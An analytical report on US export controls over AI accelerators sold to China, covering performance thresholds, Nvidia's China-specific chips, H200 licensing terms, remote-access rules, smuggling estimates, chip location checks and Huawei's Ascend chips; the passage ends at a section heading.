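The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because it is the same processor with more and faster memory. Rubin performs 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 140,000, almost nine times the H200's.

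### Chips made to fit under the limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first accelerator controls. They applied only to chips that had a processing performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 met both conditions, with a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia reduced that rate to 400 and sold the modified chip to China as the A800. It did the same with the H100 and sold the slower version as the H800.

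Both chips kept their full arithmetic speed. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The slower links between the chips made training harder, so its engineers arranged for the chips to keep calculating while they waited for data from one another.

In October 2023, BIS's second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed condition and rewrote the entry as groups .a and .b. This stopped sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia soon had three new chips for China, each just below a different limit. The H20 scores 2,370, against a limit of 2,400. The L20 has a density of 3.1, against a limit of 3.2. The L2 is denser than either but scores about 1,540, below the minimum of 1,600 for every group. Nvidia also cut its fastest gaming card to a score of about 4,700 for Chinese buyers, because gaming chips need a licence only at 4,800 or above.

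The H20 is an H100 with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. It therefore uses as much silicon and packaging as an H100, and it has more memory. A supplier short of those parts can make roughly one fewer H100 for every H20 it makes.

TPP does not count memory speed, and the H20 can read 4 terabytes a second from its memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Memory speed often limits how fast a model can generate text, both when it answers users and when it makes attempts in reinforcement learning. The H20 can therefore match or beat the H100 at these jobs with only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. TPP alone was a better guide to a chip's value in 2022, when developers used most of their training compute to process existing text.

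### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Officials used their power to notify a company directly, without changing the published thresholds, and cited the chip's memory and link speeds. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

The administration reversed itself in July and promised licences. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Few sales followed, partly because Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chips. Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October.

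On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25% of the revenue. The H200's score is almost seven times that of the H20, which the government had blocked eight months earlier.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule was much broader than the controls on China, but BIS never enforced it. It put countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy freely, while China and other arms-embargoed countries could buy almost nothing. Most other countries were each limited to 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, until the end of 2027. The rule also controlled the weights (trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models.

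Companies would have had to comply with the Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. BIS dropped it in a press release 48 hours earlier, according to Kharon, but the text stayed in the regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked government auditors whether that announcement was itself a rule that should have gone to Congress, Pillsbury reports. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a draft to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule for review, but withdrew it two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026)).

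The delay confused exporters. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for companies based or owned in arms-embargoed countries to another part of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the requirement had lapsed too. Holland & Knight (2026) explains that BIS said the requirement still applied.

On 19 November 2026, BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights. It kept the provision that extends its chip controls to foreign-made products anywhere in the world (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The same interim final rule introduced a licence requirement for data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. These changes did not let Chinese developers buy any additional chips, but countries in the middle tier no longer face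 a national limit.

### What an H200 licence requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the current terms, in force since 15 January 2026. BIS used to presume it would refuse licences for such chips. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200's bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS gives as an example, scores about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the score limit with that chip in mind.

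The seller also has to show that:

- China and Macau will receive no more than half as much computing power, in chips of that model, as American customers have received for use at home.
- The sale will not delay any American order or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users.
- No military, intelligence or weapons user will get the chips or remote access to them.
- The buyer checks who its own customers are. The seller must give BIS a list of remote users from China and several other countries.
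- An independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment in the United States.

The first condition makes it hard for Nvidia to design another chip just for China, as it did with the H20. One of the B200's two pieces of silicon, sold alone with half the memory, would score about 18,000 and fit under both technical limits. But sales to China are limited to half of American sales, so Nvidia couldn't sell the chip there until it found American buyers. BIS also restricted the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States in January 2026.

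The condition on supply protects foundry capacity but omits high-bandwidth memory, which was scarcer than processor silicon in 2025. A seller could meet the condition and still use memory that would otherwise have gone into chips for American customers.

The government's 25% comes from a tariff, not from these terms. Trump imposed the tariff on 14 January 2026 on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia has to bring each shipment to the United States for testing, so the tariff is due when the chips arrive. Taxing imports avoids a legal problem with the H20 deal, since the US constitution forbids taxes on exports. If an H200 is worth $27,000, the government collects $6,750 on each.

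### How many H200s have reached China

By July 2026 the Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Tencent and ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that month that the number of chips shipped so far was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

ByteDance and Tencent have received about 10,000 H200s each, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). US licences let each company buy up to 100,000. If all ten or so buyers have the same allowance, the US has licensed about a million H200s, and the known deliveries are about 2% of that.

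The main obstacle is now the Chinese government, which wants to protect China's own chipmakers. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that it has told companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. But the American terms apply only to users in China or Macau. If ByteDance wanted the chips for a data centre in Malaysia, BIS would still apply a presumption of denial. Putting the chips in Hong Kong would meet both governments' requirements, because American export rules treat it as part of China while Chinese customs rules treat it as separate from the mainland. However, Hong Kong does not have enough electricity for that many chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

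Nvidia does not seem to expect a quick change. Its forecast for the quarter that began in late October 2026 assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer. The 20,000 chips delivered by August were worth $540 million at $27,000 each, or about 0.5% of Nvidia's current quarterly data-centre sales.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress may soon write part of this policy into law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. Jim Banks, its Senate sponsor, presents it as support for the president. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) says the Act codifies Trump's own restrictions, and its background notes identify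 the H200 rule as the source of those restrictions.

That description suggests that H200 sales could continue case by case. Blackwell sales to China are already blocked, so the Act would not immediately take any chip away from Chinese developers, but it would stop the administration from lifting the Blackwell ban on its own until the 18 months were over. Without the Act, BIS could lift the ban as quickly as it put the H200 terms into force, which it did on the day it published them, without asking for public comment. Trump said in August 2025 that he might allow a slower version of Blackwell, and in November 2025 he ruled out selling the full chip. If the Act became law in January 2027, the 18 months would run until July 2028, which covers much of the period that Anthropic considers decisive.

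The Act is part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), and Banks got the Act into the Senate's version the same month. Negotiators then agreed on a joint text of more than 4,000 pages, which came out on 8 December. It includes the Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the chip measures gained momentum after the scandal around Jensen Huang.

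The Act was not yet law on 9 December 2026. The bill was due before the House Rules Committee that day and still needed final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). It would then need the president's signature. It looked likely to pass because negotiators had already agreed on the text. A year earlier, Banks's GAIN AI Act had passed the Senate but was left out of the joint text, MeriTalk reported.

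If the bill failed, Nvidia might not benefit. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and are already investigating the company's Chinese sales and the administration's licences, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*.

### How much computing each policy would add

Whether licensed chips make a big difference to China, as supporters of restriction and supporters of sales both assume, depends on how many chips Beijing and Washington let through. The table compares several levels of sales with ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese organisations have 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The last column uses the earlier formula for a follower's lag, in which the frontier advances by a factor of 20 a year, to show how much closer China would get to the frontier if nothing else changed.

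| Chips sold to China | H100-equivalents | Increase in China's stock | Lag shrinks by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H200s (delivered by August 2026) | 20,000 | 0.7% | 1 day |
| 1 million H20s | 150,000 | 5% | 6 days |
| 1 million H200s (all current licences) | 1 million | 36% | 5 weeks |
| 1 million B200s | 2.3 million | 81% | 10 weeks |

The percentages are rough because ChinaTalk's range runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million. A million H200s would add 56% to the lowest figure and 21% to the highest. The table also assumes that legal sales would add to China's other supply without replacing any of it. If companies that can buy H200s legally rent or smuggle fewer chips, China's total would grow by less. The H20 row understates the chip's value for running models because it counts only arithmetic performance.

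Nvidia might not be able to sell a million H200s to Chinese buyers even if Beijing agreed. Under the 50% limit, it would first have to ship two million to American users. By October 2025 it had shipped about four million Hopper chips outside China, including H100s as well as H200s.

National totals can hide what a single company could do. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H200s could perform the estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of GPT-5's training in a little over six months. ByteDance or Tencent could therefore complete a run of that size with the "trivial" deliveries, if it used all its new chips for it. With its full allowance of 100,000, either company could finish in less than three weeks. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about what the trend implies for late 2026, would take four years even with all 100,000 chips.

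Rhodium Group's scenarios are the closest published comparison, but they do not isolate licensed sales, because the tight scenario ends smuggling and unapproved renting as well as H200 sales. The American computing advantage in 2027 is 12 times under the tight policy and 7 times under the looser one, which implies about 70% more computing for Chinese firms under the looser policy. A million H200s would add 36% to China's current stock and less to the larger stock it should have in 2027, so most of that 70% probably comes from renting and smuggling.

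These figures support restricting Blackwell more strongly than restricting the H200. By this formula, even the full H200 allowance shortens China's lag by only a few weeks, and Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power as that allowance in Google's TPUs in a single quarter of 2026. A million Blackwell chips would shorten the lag by almost twice as much as the H200 allowance, and every further million would shorten it more.

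The case for sales is also weaker than it sounds. A million H200s at $27,000 each would bring in $27 billion, a quarter of what Nvidia's data-centre business earned in its latest three months. Nvidia's growth hardly depends on that revenue. The tariff would yield almost $7 billion. Huang's larger claim was that sales would keep Chinese developers loyal to CUDA and deprive Huawei of customers, but the 20,000 chips delivered so far are too few to test it. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled chips amount to about 450,000 H100-equivalents and rented chips to about a million, more than 20 and 50 times the number delivered.

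## Do the rules reach rented and smuggled chips?

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese organisations use the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, just over half of them rented or smuggled. Smuggling was always illegal, but renting was mostly legal until November 2026 because American export rules depended on where a chip went and who owned it, not on who used it over the internet.

### Renting chips that a company cannot import

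In January 2009, BIS advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). ByteDance could not expect permission to buy Blackwell chips for its own data centre in Malaysia. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to ByteDance, which would upload its training data, run the job remotely and download the finished model. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-centre company GDS, told Asia Times that the controls restricted shipments of chips but not the movement of data or trained models.

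Some rentals were illegal even then. 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* gives as examples a company on the Entity List that rents controlled chips without permission and a customer that lies to the provider about who controls it.

Training abroad became more common after April 2025, when the US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers* summarises a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were developing their newest language models in Southeast Asia. An article in the Chinese magazine Caijing, republished by 华尔街见闻, cites people in the data-centre industry who said many Chinese companies had settled on training models abroad and running them at home. Slower chips scattered around China are good enough for answering users' questions.

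In December 2025 Tencent agreed to rent 15,000 B200s from a Japanese cloud company for $1.2 billion, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). At 40% of peak speed, those chips could do about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, almost twice the estimated compute used to train GPT-5. The British company Nscale has about $3 billion in leases with Chinese firms, including a deal that will give Tencent 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia, according to Financial Times sources cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

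Nobody publishes a total for the US compute that China rents through the cloud. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The low figure comes from deals reported by journalists. For the high figure, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022 and subtracted sales to China, sales to companies that run no cloud service, and the chips reserved for American frontier developers. That leaves all the compute worldwide that Chinese companies might have rented, so the high figure is an upper bound and a poor estimate of the actual total. King thinks the actual total is probably near the low end, and ChinaTalk's simulation gave about a million.

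Kimi K3 drew Washington's attention to Chinese developers renting Nvidia chips abroad. In August 2026, BIS was reviewing these rentals, which were legal, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 12 November, Chinese companies were rushing to rent more chips before the rules changed, three people told Reuters (*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, AsiaOne, 2026).

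### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule has two main parts. The first requires a licence to export advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre if the exporter has "knowledge" that it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company avoids finding out. Nvidia or a server maker therefore has to ask who the data centre's customers are.

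Morrison Foerster explains that the licence requirement also applies after the sale. A data centre that starts with Japanese customers and later rents enough chips to Tencent needs a licence for the change, even if it had no part in the original export. The rule has no exemption for foreign-made servers with only a small share of American parts.

The rules classify customers by where they or their ultimate parents have their headquarters. ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese, while a German carmaker's office in Shanghai does not. Garekar (2026) points out in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that data centres will have to trace their clients' ownership through shell companies and subsidiaries.

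Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions". The threat concerns future supplies because the chips have already left the United States. A cloud company that wants Rubin chips next year therefore has a much stronger reason to comply than one that plans to close in two years.

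The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. The Commerce Department says these countries have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if exporters file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

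Nscale's deal in Indonesia falls under both parts. The company is British, so its suppliers need a licence to send any chips there. The 6,000 GB300s for Tencent would also exceed the limit at least 18-fold. An American cloud company could import the same chips without a licence, but would still need one to rent them to Tencent.

The rule has gaps. Stan reports that it exempts recommendation systems, which choose products or videos for users. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest on chips that can also train language models, so officials would need to know which jobs a rented cluster was running. The rule also applies only when a chip is exported or transferred in a foreign country, so Chinese companies can apparently still rent chips inside the United States, such as those Nvidia sells to a data centre in Texas.

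The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, could close the second gap. It would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but it was still before the Senate in August.

### What the limit allows

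The limit equals about 760 H100s (each with a TPP of about 15,800), 330 B200s or 86 Rubin GPUs. One Vera Rubin rack, with a TPP of about 10 million, would stay below the limit, but two would exceed it.

At 40% of peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 760 H100s would do:

760 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days

This is how long they would take to repeat some well-known runs, using Epoch AI's estimates:

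| Training run | FLOP | Time with 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 5 months |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 7 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |
| Largest run of late 2026, if the trend continued | 5 × 10²⁷ | 530 years |

Training with 8-bit numbers would take about half as long. Without a licence, a Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power to repeat the DeepSeek run that alarmed US officials in early 2025, but not enough for anything close to a 2026 frontier run.

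The limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share work and data as a single system. Otherwise a provider could split a large cluster between neighbouring buildings to keep each one under the limit. The rule restricts research less than large training runs, because experiments often need only a few hundred chips at a time and could still run at separate sites.

### BIS's reasons and the host countries' objections

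BIS (2026) wrote that the aim was to align controls on remote access with those on physical shipments. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that, according to the rule's more specific text, the rule will make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

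Singapore has the clearest complaint. Garekar describes a two-tier system in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google can bring in chips under an exemption while their Singaporean competitors wait for licences. Stan (2026) reported in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* that Singapore's government said it was exploring "trusted access" for local companies, and that its digital minister, Josephine Teo, was talking to US officials.

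The abandoned Diffusion Rule favoured American companies in a similar way. It would have let approved cloud companies build beyond a country's limit on chip imports, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). A reasonable argument for the exemption is that American officials can inspect and punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. The exemption would also have given American cloud companies an advantage in a growing market.

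Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, and analysts expect closer scrutiny of chips to slow the industry's growth, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government still told data centres to follow the American rules. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce said the country did not want to become a hub for sending American chips on to China, and Indonesia asked companies how the rule would affect them, according to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026). Washington has threatened import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion, so governments have a reason to object quietly.

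Data-centre companies have also been cautious. Serene Nah, who runs the American company Digital Realty's Asia-Pacific business, pointed out that the rule was still an interim one. Companies can send BIS comments until 19 January 2027, and the law firm Morrison Foerster advises them to address the size of the limit and the method of adding up linked sites. The firm also calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". Those claims could matter to companies that relied on BIS's old advice when they rented chips to Chinese customers.

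### How many chips smugglers have moved

CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) uses indirect evidence to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. One of its sources was a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for restricted chips. The quantities sellers mentioned implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, because sellers can easily exaggerate and several may offer the same chips.

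Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses indictments and investigative journalism to identify nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. After allowing for undetected smuggling, it gives a median estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's figure of 450,000 falls inside this range. The known cases are fairly solid evidence for the bottom of the range, but everything above it depends on a guess about how often smugglers get caught.

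Customs records provide a partly independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 120,000 H200s at $27,000 each, or fewer after paying for the rest of the server. A sixfold gap in this product is suspicious, although countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade data and Chinese government records to identify three routes, including direct purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes.

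Courts have confirmed only a small part of this trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. That is about 6,000 chips, or 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China. The prosecutors said 400 A100s had already arrived. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging they misled server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The Singapore investigation also involves servers from the American company Super Micro, and the country's home affairs ministry has complained that US agencies did little to help.

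The largest suspected case is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Ang reports an allegation that it directed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections. During an inquiry the FBI had requested, Indonesian officials raided a subsidiary's office and found server racks without their GPUs, which suggests that the chips were never installed there but does not show where they went.

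Legality depends on whether Megaspeed's chips left Southeast Asia. Renting them to Chinese companies from its own data centres there was generally legal at the time, but shipping them to China without a licence was smuggling. At $15,000 to $27,000 each, $7.5 billion would buy 280,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is comparable to ChinaTalk's estimate for all smuggling, so counting the same chips as both rented and smuggled would greatly overstate China's total.

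### Location checks and audits

The Chip Security Act is meant to show when exported chips have gone missing. As of 9 December 2026 it was not law, but it was part of the agreed text of the annual defence bill. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Under that version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the mechanism could be software, hardware or regular inspections, and Commerce would choose which to require. Sellers would have to tell BIS when a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be.

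A trusted server can estimate how far away a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply, which carries a digital signature that only that chip can produce. A chip in southern Malaysia can answer a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light. As long as its signing key stays secret, a distant chip cannot pass for a nearby one, though a slow network can make a nearby chip look distant. The check gives only a rough distance, but that is enough to tell Malaysia from China. A chip that stops answering might be in China, switched off or broken, so somebody would have to investigate.

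Inspectors can find out by counting. If 2% of a data centre's chips are missing and an inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

p = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

With 150 checks, this is 95%, and the number hardly changes with the size of the data centre, so a visit need not be very expensive. Getting inspectors into hundreds of foreign buildings, preferably without warning, is harder. Rehman objects that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, which would give a dishonest owner time to prepare.

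Neither location checks nor inspections can detect illegal renting. A chip in Malaysia that trains a model for a Chinese company passes every location check, and an inspector finds it in the right rack. Officials need the data centre's customer records to detect the renting. The Act could also do little about chips already smuggled into China.

Nvidia objects mainly on security grounds. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that building back doors or kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. A location check doesn't have to include a kill switch, so his argument applies only partly. But any added software can contain flaws, and customers may doubt that it does only what the seller says. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. If foreign buyers shared that suspicion,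 the Act could help Huawei sell chips to them.

The cost depends on what Commerce requires. Software for chips that already have secure signing keys would add little to the price of a $27,000 accelerator, whereas new hardware would require a redesign. Chip companies would also have to investigate false alarms from millions of chips.

Rehman complains that the Act would take effect too slowly. Commerce would have a year to require a mechanism, up from 180 days in the first version, from May 2025. Under the March text, stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passed. If the final text keeps these deadlines, the first checks could start as late as December 2027, near the end of the period that Anthropic considers decisive.

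### How much the gaps matter

The earlier formula for a follower's lag gives a rough idea of what perfect enforcement would have achieved. The table starts from ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents and removes the chips that came by each route:

| Route removed | H100-equivalents left | China falls further behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | 2.35 million | 3 weeks |
| Renting abroad | 1.8 million | 8 weeks |
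| Both | 1.35 million | 3 months |

Rented and smuggled chips more than doubled China's computing power, which gives some support to Anthropic's explanation for China's continued success. It also means that the performance of Chinese models since 2022 is only weak evidence that tight controls would fail. Dario Amodei's view that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but not a hundred billion needs adjusting, because Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is worth about $18 billion at $27,000 per H100-equivalent.

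Three months is still much less than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to gain by also stopping distillation. But national totals may understate the effect on the best developers, because those developers do so much of their training abroad. By the same formula, a developer that lost nine tenths of its computing power would fall about nine months further behind. Moonshot expects that its major releases would take twice as long without overseas chips, which also suggests a serious loss.

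These gaps are a stronger argument against how Washington ran the controls until November 2026 than against having controls at all. Renting was the larger gap and is easier to close than smuggling, because a data centre with thousands of chips is hard to hide and needs new chips every few years. But the new rule does not ban renting. If BIS grants licences freely, Chinese developers will keep most of their overseas computing, though Washington will have a better record of who uses it.

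## Can Chinese-designed chips replace American ones?

Chinese developers who lost their rented and smuggled Nvidia chips would have to rely mainly on accelerators designed in China. ChinaTalk estimates that these provided about 900,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. By the earlier formula for a follower's lag, China would fall about four and a half months further behind if it had only those chips. After that, the gap would depend mostly on how many chips Chinese factories could make, because developers have already trained large models on Chinese designs.

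### How the chips compare

The table uses the companies' published figures where they exist. The 910C figures come partly from SemiAnalysis, and the Cambricon figures are outside estimates. Link speeds count both directions. Rubin's memory and link speeds are the ones Nvidia announced in January 2026.

| Chip | 8-bit operations (trillions a second) | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Link speed (TB/s) | H100-equivalents |
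|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1,560 | 128 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 144 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 960 (2025 plan) | 2,000 | 288 | 9.6 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | about 630 | 80 | 2.0 | Not published | 0.3 |
| Alibaba T-Head Zhenwu 810E | Not published | 96 | Not published | 0.7 | Unknown |
| Moore Threads S5000 | 1,000 | 80 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
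| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 192 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 | 288 | 22.0 | 3.6 | 8.8 |

Developers train language models with floating-point numbers. The 950DT handles these directly in 8 bits, while the 910C has to use 16 bits and manages about 780 trillion operations a second. The 910C reaches its 8-bit speed only with whole numbers, so comparing the two chips' 8-bit speeds is misleading and makes the 950DT look like a step backwards. The 950DT also has much faster links.

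Huawei planned to release the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027. It has since split the chip into two versions and moved the training version forward by three quarters, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). If the 2025 specifications still hold, Huawei will have a chip in early 2027 that matches the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's 2022 chip and has almost three times its memory speed.

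Software also holds Chinese chips back. Huawei wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). But Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Moore Threads each have their own software, whereas Nvidia's customers share a single system. An engineer who writes a fast routine for one Chinese company's chips therefore usually has to adapt it for the others.

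### Joining more chips together

Huawei makes up for slower chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs so closely that a developer can treat them much like one rack of Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis compared it in April 2025 with the GB200 NVL72, then Nvidia's best rack:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit operations (quadrillions a second) | 300 | 180 |
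| High-bandwidth memory | 49 TB | 14 TB |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Watts per trillion operations a second | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Huawei's system is faster than a GB200 rack and has more than three times the memory, but it uses 2.3 times as much electricity for the same arithmetic. A 10²⁷ FLOP training run takes 100,000 H100s about 290 days. Finishing it in the same time would take about 128,000 Ascend 910Cs drawing 187 megawatts, while GB200 racks with the same total speed would draw about 80 megawatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $60 million, which is small compared with the $1 billion or more it would cost to rent the chips. China can sustain the higher power use as long as it has spare generating capacity.

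Large systems also break down more often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, 419 unexpected faults interrupted the work in 54 days. If each of n chips causes f interruptions a day, the average time between interruptions is

1 / (n × f) days

At Meta's rate, training on 128,000 chips would be interrupted every 24 minutes, while training on the 40,000 GPUs in the equivalent GB200 racks would be interrupted every 76 minutes. Developers regularly save the model's state so that they lose less work, but every restart wastes time. Each CloudMatrix also has 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per accelerator, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Nvidia connects the GPUs within its rack with copper cables, which fail less often and use less power.

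Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950, has up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets. Between six and seven of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks can do as much 8-bit arithmetic. The Atlas has about nine times as much memory as those racks, which helps with models too large to fit on fewer chips, but building it takes far more factory output for the same computing power.

### What SMIC can make

Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, so SMIC now makes its processors. SMIC's main advanced process is roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7-nanometre process from 2018. Without extreme-ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes with older equipment. Each pass takes time and can introduce defects. In December 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found a Huawei phone chip made with a newer SMIC process, which was denser but still behind TSMC's 5-nanometre process.

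Defects are worst for large chips. If they are scattered at random, the share of working chips is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D the number of defects per unit of area. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield on the 910C had risen to nearly 40%, from 20% a year earlier. Each 910C contains two pieces of silicon (dies) of about 6.65 square centimetres. A 40% yield implies about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, at which 86% of phone chips with an area of 1.1 square centimetres would work. SMIC can therefore make phone chips comfortably and still throw away most of its AI chips.

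A wafer holds about 80 dies of this size. At 40% yield, that gives 32 good ones, enough for 16 Ascend 910Cs. To make 600,000 910Cs a year, SMIC would need just over 3,000 wafers a month, or twice as many at 20% yield. Most outside estimates put its advanced capacity at tens of thousands of wafers a month. Chips for phones and other products use much of that, but SMIC could still make more Ascend dies if Huawei had the memory to go with them.

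### The shortage of memory

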